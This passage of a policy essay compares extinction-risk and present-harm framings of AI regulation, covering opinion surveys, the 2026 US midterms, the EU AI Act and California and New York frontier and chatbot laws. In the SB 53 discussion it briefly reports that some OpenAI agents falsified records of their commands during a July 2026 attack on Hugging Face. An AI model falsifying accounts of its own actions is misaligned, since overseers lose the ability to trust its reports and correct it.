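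People who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favoured safety more, while left–right ideology made no difference. Well-educated, well-paid people in managerial or professional jobs favoured it less, and most legislators come from that group. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not compare extinction with present harms, and someone who prefers "safety" in the abstract may not accept a pause that delays a new medicine.

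*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examines policies closer to those that supporters of limits want. It uses a nationally representative American survey from 2023, part of a series run by the non-profit Sentience Institute. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning advanced systems, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support either. These are correlations, so they don't show that frightening someone would make them support a ban. But they suggest that campaigners who attack politicians as the industry's servants may weaken support for regulation by reducing trust in the government.

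### An evening at Harvard

Some people do find the argument about extinction persuasive when they hear it at length. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people who responded both before and after.

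The main question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The newcomers' answers shifted most, while 61% of people overall did not change their answer.

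| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience was unusual because people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence. There was no comparison group at Harvard, the speaker helped to write up the results, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him. The fall among experts comes from two people. An hour of argument can apparently move interested newcomers, but a thirty-second campaign advertisement may not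 have the same effect on people who did not ask for it.

### What officials say

Legislators are more like the Harvard audience in that a campaigner can sometimes get half an hour with them. According to the technology founder's essay, which otherwise argues against leading with extinction, the British campaign group ControlAI used catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. That is impressive for a team of three, but nobody sent a similar team to talk about children and chatbots, so we can't say that catastrophe was the better subject.

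Surveys of officials measure their opinions without testing any message. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

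The officials mostly expected familiar harms, with 83% foreseeing more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. 80% considered stricter data privacy useful, 76% retraining, 72% rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, and 52% audits of hiring tools for bias. Republicans and Democrats agreed on most of the risks but less on what to do, so convincing a Republican that AI is dangerous may not be enough to win a vote for a particular rule.

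Both ChatGPT and the warnings about AI may have contributed to the rise. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the second survey took place in May and June 2023, just after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement. The survey can't separate the two effects. It is also more than three years old, and most of these officials did not expect to make decisions about AI soon.

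### The themes of the 2026 midterms

Elections show what politicians think will persuade voters, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. In the November 2026 US midterms, the successful Democrats who discussed AI focused mainly on data centres and the power of technology companies. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, name Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. Both appealed to voters' unease about data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also attributes Democratic victories in key races partly to opposition to data centres.

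Two networks of *super PACs*, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, opposed each other over AI regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic. It spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates for Congress it backed won. Leading the Future wants lighter rules, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won.

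Those totals seem to favour the opponents of regulation, but many of their candidates had safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees lost nine of twelve competitive races called by the next morning. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. The most surprising loss was that of Senator Darline Graham, in a state Trump had won by 18 points. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the committees were changing tactics even before the vote, in response to hostility from both parties.

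None of this isolates the effect of a message about AI. Democrats did well almost everywhere, so Republicans backed by AI money would have lost seats anyway. Supporting regulation did not guarantee success either. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in June although Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million against him. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, but it does not name the pollster, and the 56% would include voters worried only about their electricity bills.

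Candidates do not seem to have won by warning of extinction, and politicians apparently see no need to choose one theme. Greg Casar, who proposed a ban on superintelligence in September, said after the election that Democrats must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Public First supported both Manny Rutinel of Colorado, known for a law on algorithmic discrimination, and Scott Wiener of California, known for a law on catastrophic risks.

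### Whether the best message depends on the policy

Campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe to win support for moderate rules. Participants in the Engagious groups supported six measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing, incident reports and an emergency off switch, but not a pause, a cap or a ban. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general.

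Those would demand much more, and visible harms justify them less well. A parent who is angry about a chatbot can be satisfied with a safer chatbot while companies go on training larger models. Opposition to data centres is a partial exception, because fewer data centres mean less computing power for everything, including frontier training. The founder's essay says local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. Such opposition could slow AI even if nobody fears extinction, but it limits computing power for a hospital's software as well as for a dangerous training run, and companies can build elsewhere.

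The same essay contrasts a protest by the campaign group PauseAI, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition of more than 1,800 names that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition is easier than travelling to a march, and the town's residents could win outright, whereas no march in London can stop AI development worldwide. Part of the difference may therefore come from what people were asked to do and what they could achieve, rather than from the fears that motivated them.

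No one has yet published the experiment that would settle this, which would give people different warnings at random and then ask them all about the same policies, from age checks to a ban. If warnings about extinction raised support only for the ban, campaigners for limits would have a reason to keep using them, even though they persuade fewer people to sign a general petition.

They would also need to know how long the effect lasts. Kestin and Soares asked their questions again the same evening, and none of the message tests includes results from weeks later. The surveys of local officials cover a year, but nobody controlled what those officials heard between surveys. A bill can take more than a year to pass, and its supporters need voters to still care when legislators vote on it.

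## Which framing has produced laws

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have passed AI laws of both kinds, and most recorded their reasons in writing. European laws open with *recitals*, numbered paragraphs that justify the rules. American bills often include findings, and governors usually explain why they sign or veto a bill. These reasons are meant for the public. A governor who fears driving away employers may write about good policy design instead, so the documents show which arguments politicians were willing to use but are only indirect evidence of their motives.

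### How Europe's law on uses came to cover models

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would regulate AI according to its use. A program that screens job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. The strict category, called *high-risk*, also covers decisions on credit, school admissions and welfare benefits, all standard concerns of the human-centred agenda. According to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023), the word "chatbot" appeared once in the 108-page proposal.

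Duties for the models underneath such products came later. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, dates the idea to August 2021, when the Future of Life Institute and others told the Commission that its draft did not address models that cut across all the categories. Slovenia, which then chaired the talks between member states, suggested treating these models separately that November. France developed the proposal in 2022, and by the end of that year the member states had agreed on some duties. Uuk works for the institute, which helped to shape these rules and later published the pause letter, so he has a reason to stress its foresight. Still, if his dates are right, governments had begun working on these duties before the warnings of 2023.

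The European Parliament moved later. In February 2023 Dragoş Tudorache, who helped lead its work on the act, told Reuters that the act would not cover generative AI in depth. "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator," he said. On 17 April, less than four weeks after the pause letter, the dozen members drafting the law signed their own open letter, in which they agreed with parts of the pause letter and asked world leaders for a summit on controlling advanced AI.

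That same day Tudorache and his colleague Brando Benifei proposed requiring companies with generative AI to disclose the copyrighted material they train on. This was much closer to what the *Stochastic Parrots* group had asked for in its reply to the pause letter, and had nothing to do with losing control of a machine. So the letter may have helped to get legislators' attention, but they first addressed a present harm. The popularity of ChatGPT probably mattered more than the letter or the reply. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. The app, the letter and the lobbying all came within months of each other, so nobody can separate their effects.

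Negotiators settled the final text in December 2023. Every company that supplies a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) places further duties on companies whose models have *systemic risk*. They must test these models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* explains that regulators presume a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

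These are the European rules closest to the limits agenda, but legislators justified them by more than the risk of catastrophe. The European Union's *Recital 110* lists systemic risks including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The rules also set no limit on the speed of development, and a company may train as large a model as it likes, provided that it deals with the risks.

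### The timetable Europe changed in 2026

The act applies in stages, and a second law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed some of the dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, among them social scoring and most emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; marking of synthetic media by new systems |
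| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery without consent and on child sexual abuse material; marking by systems already on sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information from AI model companies, evaluate their models, order changes or withdrawal from the market, and fine the companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Duties for hiring tools were due to begin the same month, but legislators had just postponed them by sixteen months. Taken alone, that month's events might suggest that Europe prioritised regulating powerful models over protecting people from unfair treatment by software.

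The legislators wrote in the recitals that technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up authorities, and that companies would face much higher costs if the rules applied anyway. They did not say that biased hiring had turned out to be a lesser danger. Those administrative problems affect the two sets of rules very unequally. The Commission's AI Office, which according to Uuk has more than 125 staff, is the only enforcer of the rules for models. More than twenty companies have signed a voluntary code that helps them show they comply. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. For high-risk uses, regulators in 27 countries have to supervise a huge number of suppliers and users.

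The amendments also contain a concession that may matter more than the delay. A company that has lawfully sold one copy of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling copies afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't change the design. A supplier of hiring software therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change as little as possible, even if a change would make the product fairer. The legislators also softened companies' obligation to train their staff in AI. They allowed more organisations to use sensitive personal data to check for bias, but that permission "does not create any obligation" to check.

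Europe's harshest penalties for AI apply to a present harm, the creation of non-consensual intimate imagery. Suppliers may not sell a system meant to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Nobody may use any system for that purpose. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That percentage is more than twice the maximum for a model company that ignores a systemic risk.

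Enforcing the ban will be harder than passing it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still available on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta that day to ask what they were doing about such apps.

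### California's veto and what followed

California has tried twice to regulate catastrophic risk. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and would have had to hire outside auditors every year.

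Wiener argued for early action, saying "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The article lists Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety among the supporters. Economic Security California Action, one of the co-sponsors, came from a different tradition. Its *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) objects to the power of large technology companies and to the loss of a public computing service that the bill would have set up.

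Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the size threshold. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict rules even when it did something trivial. He wanted a law that considered whether people used a system for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also contrasted the bill with more than a dozen he had just signed on "specific, known risks", which suggests a preference for addressing present harms, but he agreed with Wiener about not waiting for a major catastrophe and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

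Business had a simpler objection. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked the governor and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Newsom had rejected that kind of threshold in 2024, so either his stated objection wasn't decisive or he had since changed his mind.

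The biggest change was in how much the state would demand. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require a shutdown switch or outside audits, and the developer decides what goes into its plan.

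In the findings, the legislature names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophes. Newsom argued differently in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), where he wrote about public safety, cybersecurity, national security and a balance with innovation but did not mention loss of control. The title of his office's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), presents the law as a benefit to the industry.

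The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much discretion the law leaves to developers. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, which this one did not. A model's deception of its developer can also count, and some of OpenAI's agents did falsify records of their commands. But the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, so the first condition may well hold. Whether the second holds is a judgement that OpenAI makes first. Any report it filed would be exempt from the state's public records law, so the public would have to rely on anonymised summaries, due annually from 2027.

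Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes a related complaint, that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their own promises and has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but Newsom himself had conceded that the law "does a little, not enough". The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. The European maximum is 3% of revenue, which would be $15 million for a firm with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53 requires to publish a plan.

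### Chatbots and firing

California's laws on present harms have a similar history. In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as they would to a friend. Operators must make clear that the user is talking to a machine when someone might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the child every three hours to take a break and take steps to keep sexual images out of the conversation. Users harmed by a violation can sue. Newsom's reasons were much more concrete than in his message on SB 53, since he referred to young people such technology had already hurt. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, had campaigned for the bill.

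But in the same month he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm. He thought it might amount to a total ban for children. Both bills responded to harm to the same victims and had much the same supporters.

He also vetoed SB 7 that month, which would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems to make decisions about them, and barred employers from relying on such systems alone to discipline or fire people. He objected that the bill burdened businesses that used even harmless tools, much like his 2024 objection about large models doing trivial tasks. In 2026 California adopted a law on firing decisions that employers leave to AI alone, so here too the state passed a law after an earlier bill failed.

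New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a rule against releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this rule, cut the fines and brought the text close to California's. The act still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois legislators also took up frontier AI in SB 315.

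The main federal result of the alarm in September 2026 was the White House accord on voluntary safety standards. The accord is not really a law, because no court can enforce it.

| Measure | Harm supporters argued from | Notable backers | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Discrimination, unsafe products | European Commission, rights groups | Manage risks, test, allow human oversight | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
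| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Accidents, attacks, loss of control, bias | Member states, Parliament, Future of Life Institute | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Enforceable since August |
| EU ban on intimate imagery | Sexual abuse of women and children | Members of the European Parliament | Do not sell or use such systems | In force since 2 December |
| SB 1047 (California) | Mass casualties, cyberattacks | AI safety groups, an economic justice group | Safety plan, shutdown switch, audits | Vetoed in 2024 |
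| SB 53 (California) | Hacking, biological attacks, loss of control | AI safety groups, labour, Anthropic | Publish and follow a plan, report incidents | In force |
| SB 243 (California) | Suicide and sexual content among minors | Bereaved parents | Warnings, a procedure for suicidal users | In force |
| Law on AI-only firing (California) | Software that dismisses workers | Trade unions | Do not leave firing to AI alone | Adopted in 2026 |
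| RAISE Act (New York) | Catastrophic misuse and malfunction | AI safety groups | Publish a plan, report incidents in 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Dangers of advanced AI | Trump and technology firms | Voluntary standards | No legal force |

### Whether a scandal opens the way

The European ban on AI-generated intimate imagery is the clearest case of an incident leading to a law. The Commission's draft of November 2025 was meant to simplify the AI Act and contained no ban. After the scandal over Grok's fake nudes at New Year, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, proposed one, and negotiators had a deal by 7 May. AFP's *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) linked the deal to worldwide outrage over the scandal. The ban began to apply eleven months after the scandal began. In The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that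 can generate fake nude images*, Michael McNamara, a lead negotiator, argues for the ban entirely in terms of the harm to victims, such as a schoolgirl who finds a fake picture of herself online.

The scandal's timing also helped the ban, because an amending law was already going through Parliament. Few companies would publicly defend the right to sell undressing software, and the maker of a legitimate image generator can comply by installing filters. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 had the same advantages. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2.

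Scandals achieve less when the remedy is expensive. The AI Act classifies software that decides who gets benefits as high-risk, but its requirements for that software will not apply until almost seven years after the Dutch benefits affair brought down a government. Sewell Setzer's death led to a law in twenty months, but that law was the milder of the two bills that reached the governor.

Supporters of limits have passed laws without a disaster to prompt them. SB 53 became law ten months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the legislators who passed it relied largely on forecasts and expert testimony. The attack had not led to a binding federal law by the end of November 2026, when Dario Amodei was still asking for one, but we can't conclude much from that yet. The European negotiators needed four months to agree on a ban that hardly anyone opposed, and they already had a bill, whereas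 members of Congress spent much of the autumn campaigning.

### Whether it helps to regulate only a few firms

Frontier laws bind very few companies, because only a handful can both use 10²⁶ calculations on a model and earn more than $500 million a year. A rule on hiring or firing may affect every employer in the state, including some who vote for the governor and know little about AI. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

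A law that covers few companies is easier to run, as Europe's experience with its two sets of duties suggests, but it is less clear that such a law is easier to pass. Large companies can afford lobbyists, and a firm that would bear much of the cost has a strong reason to hire them. SB 1047 would also have bound only a few developers, and it failed, although SB 53, which had the same author, governor and computing threshold and addressed the same main fear, became law.

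The cost of compliance explains the difference better. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so the law mostly required the leaders to continue and the others to catch up. Anthropic supported the bill, and an analysis for the California State Assembly lists the other supporters as a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology firms, opposed it, but three other business associations, including CalChamber, said they would drop their opposition if legislators amended it. Cost was not the only thing that had changed, since Newsom had commissioned an expert report after his veto and could say that the new bill built on it. We can't tell how much the report persuaded him and how much it allowed him to sign without embarrassment.

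Broad laws against present harms have also struggled because many people have something to lose from them, even when the injustices they address are documented. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports that businesses strongly resisted attempts at comprehensive state laws and the federal government discouraged them. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill against algorithmic discrimination in March 2025. Colorado passed one in 2024, but its legislature postponed it before it took effect.

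### What a count of laws can tell us

By a simple count, concern about present harms has produced more laws than concern about frontier models. American states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Only two states, California and New York, enacted laws specifically on frontier models that year. Many of the other measures covered deepfakes, chatbots or government use of AI, though not all of them dealt with harm.

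The count of laws is weak evidence of which argument is more persuasive, because it leaves out the bills that failed. In a hypothetical example, legislators introduce 500 bills on present harms and pass 50, and introduce 10 on frontier models and pass 2. Present-harm bills produce far more laws, but only 10% of them pass, compared with 20% of frontier bills. Even these rates would be misleading if the present-harm bills imposed stricter requirements, or if sponsors introduced frontier bills only in states where they expected to win.

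Many laws are also hard to classify. A researcher could file SB 53 under extinction because of its findings on loss of control, or under corporate accountability because of its rules on whistleblowers and false statements. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) welcomes the law for opening up access to computing power as well as for its safety rules. The European duties for powerful models are just as mixed. Two researchers who classify such laws differently may get opposite results from the same list.

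The best evidence comes from comparing bills that share a framing but differ in strength. In California, the weaker SB 53 became law after SB 1047 failed, and the weaker SB 243 became law while AB 1064 failed. New York's legislators saved the RAISE Act by removing its strictest rule. These few cases, all from two states with Democratic governors, are not proof, but they suggest that the burden a bill places on companies has mattered more than whether its supporters talked about extinction or about children. The European ban on intimate imagery also fits this pattern, since it is severe towards people who make undressing apps but places little burden on nearly everyone else.

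The framing may still affect what kind of law is passed. Arguments about present harms have led to outright bans, such as those on social scoring and fake nudes, because legislators could describe exactly what they wanted to stop. Arguments about catastrophe have so far led mostly to laws requiring plans, tests and reports, which suit a danger that nobody can yet describe precisely. Those laws could help a government decide later whether to slow development, but no law in the table requires a company to delay training its next model.

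## Where the two sides have worked together and where their demands conflict

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The broadest alliance so far formed around the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the pause letter. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". An accompanying paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

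The condition about scientific consensus restates the limits agenda. The condition about the public goes further, because even a superintelligence that scientists had shown to be controllable would stay illegal if people didn't want it. That is close to what the *Stochastic Parrots* group asked for in 2023, when they complained that the people AI affects had no say. Neither condition specifies who decides, so a government that turned the sentence into law would have to choose which scientists count, how many make a consensus, and whether public buy-in means a referendum, a vote in a legislature or an opinion poll.

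The context paragraph also lists several concerns, including economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties and dignity, national security risks and extinction, according to Gizmodo. A trade unionist and someone who fears runaway machines could therefore support the same demand for different reasons.

More than 700 people had signed when the statement appeared, according to Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*, and the Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 by the end of the month. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute's list of prominent supporters does not include the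 heads of those companies. Three of them had signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, but that was easier for them to sign because it called the risk a priority without calling for a ban on what their companies are trying to build.

The same list includes none of the *Stochastic Parrots* group. Their absence makes sense if they think, as Gebru does, that companies market faulty products as superintelligent, because asking for a ban on superintelligence concedes that somebody may soon be able to build it.

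No government has adopted the prohibition, and the statement has not yet stopped any AI development. It did move the demand from open letters into a bill in Congress, introduced by Sanders and Casar. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, called the bill a radical position that was "nevertheless gaining traction", but expected none of the rival AI bills to pass in 2026.

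### Opposition to preemption

Campaigns against preemption have achieved more, partly because the allies only had to block something. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. States that went on enforcing such laws would have lost federal money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). The Senate passed her amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

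The moratorium would have hurt both agendas. It would have covered state laws on deepfakes and automated hiring, as well as California's SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months later. Even Dario Amodei had written in the *New York Times* that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt.

Supporters of preemption then tried to put it in the annual defence bill and failed again. According to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, Republican leaders next hoped to attach it to a package of bills on children's safety online. This was a clever tactic, because opponents of preemption would have had to vote against the child-safety bills too.

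Trump also acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". Civil rights organisations, in a statement published by the Lawyers' Committee, objected that the order would stop states from protecting people, disproportionately Black people and other people of color, from biased and unsafe products. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president cannot cancel state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override them. WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that the proposal also included protection for children and limits on electricity costs. Josh Gottheimer,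 a Democratic congressman, said the proposal avoided real accountability "under the guise of protecting children".

The dispute did not follow party lines. In Utah a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill that combined the two agendas. It would have required the largest developers to publish a plan for public safety and, if many children could use their chatbots, a plan for protecting them. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House told the state's Senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many factors affect a primary, but his position on AI evidently did not prevent him from winning. In June he was one of 203 state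 legislators from 42 states who signed a letter opposing a federal freeze on state AI laws.

Blocking federal bills has not protected every state law. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law, so the suits may only have sped up a weakening that was already under way. Still, the main loss so far from the campaign against state laws has been a law on present harms.

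Allies can easily cooperate against a common opponent because they can oppose the same clause for different reasons. Cooperation becomes difficult when someone offers one of them a federal law in return for accepting the clause.

### The search for members

Other alliances exist because the limits side needs more supporters. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race took place outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published that April, estimated the crowd at a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. It argued that the AI safety community had chosen to work through private meetings and long technical essays, and so had few ordinary supporters when it needed them. In a survey two years earlier, 17 prominent safety experts named insularity as one of the field's main mistakes.

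Transformer also reports that the community stayed apart because many of its members feared that campaigning on jobs or surveillance might push extinction out of legislation altogether. This is the reverse of the distraction claim. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replied that jobs and surveillance are what people feel now and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. His reply is consistent with the experiments on headlines, in which worry about one danger did not reduce worry about another. But legislation can cover only so many issues, and a coalition whose members care mostly about jobs may well accept a bill that deals only with jobs.

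The Future of Life Institute has tried hardest to recruit allies. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) announced on 4 March a set of principles shared by faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners. One of the principles, according to Particle.news' *Broad Coalition Unveils 'Pro‑Human AI' Declaration Calling for Human Control*, was to prevent AI monopolies, which was not among the pause letter's demands.

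The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a more permanent version of the same idea, with more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, whose Project Liberty campaigns for people to control their own data. Both organisations sit on the steering committee with the philanthropic group Omidyar, Ergo Impact, and Mila, the Canadian AI research institute that Bengio founded. The members include AI Safety Asia and Americans for Responsible Innovation, but also the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on rights and democracy. The coalition wants AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair". It plans to coordinate policy work, design alternative AI systems, run campaigns, create demand for better products, and help countries other than the United States and China work together. It does not yet claim to have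 changed a law.

Groups in the human-centred tradition had less need to join the Pro-Human coalition, because they already had one of their own. In July 2025 more than 90 labour, civil rights, environmental and consumer organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan. ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer groups launch 'People's AI Action Plan' to counter free-for-all development* reports that they wanted to put ordinary Americans rather than technology billionaires at the centre of policy. The list of signatories published by the AI Now Institute includes EPIC, the research institute Data & Society, and Gebru's DAIR Institute. None of the three is on the Pro-Human coalition's steering committee. An alliance gives the limits side numbers and credibility, but the benefit to DAIR is less obvious, because it might not want the money and might distrust the conservative allies.

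### Whether a slowdown protects the companies in front

When the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, smaller companies accused them of protecting their lead. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and says a freeze would let whoever has the best model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers. Perplexity advised being sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its position.

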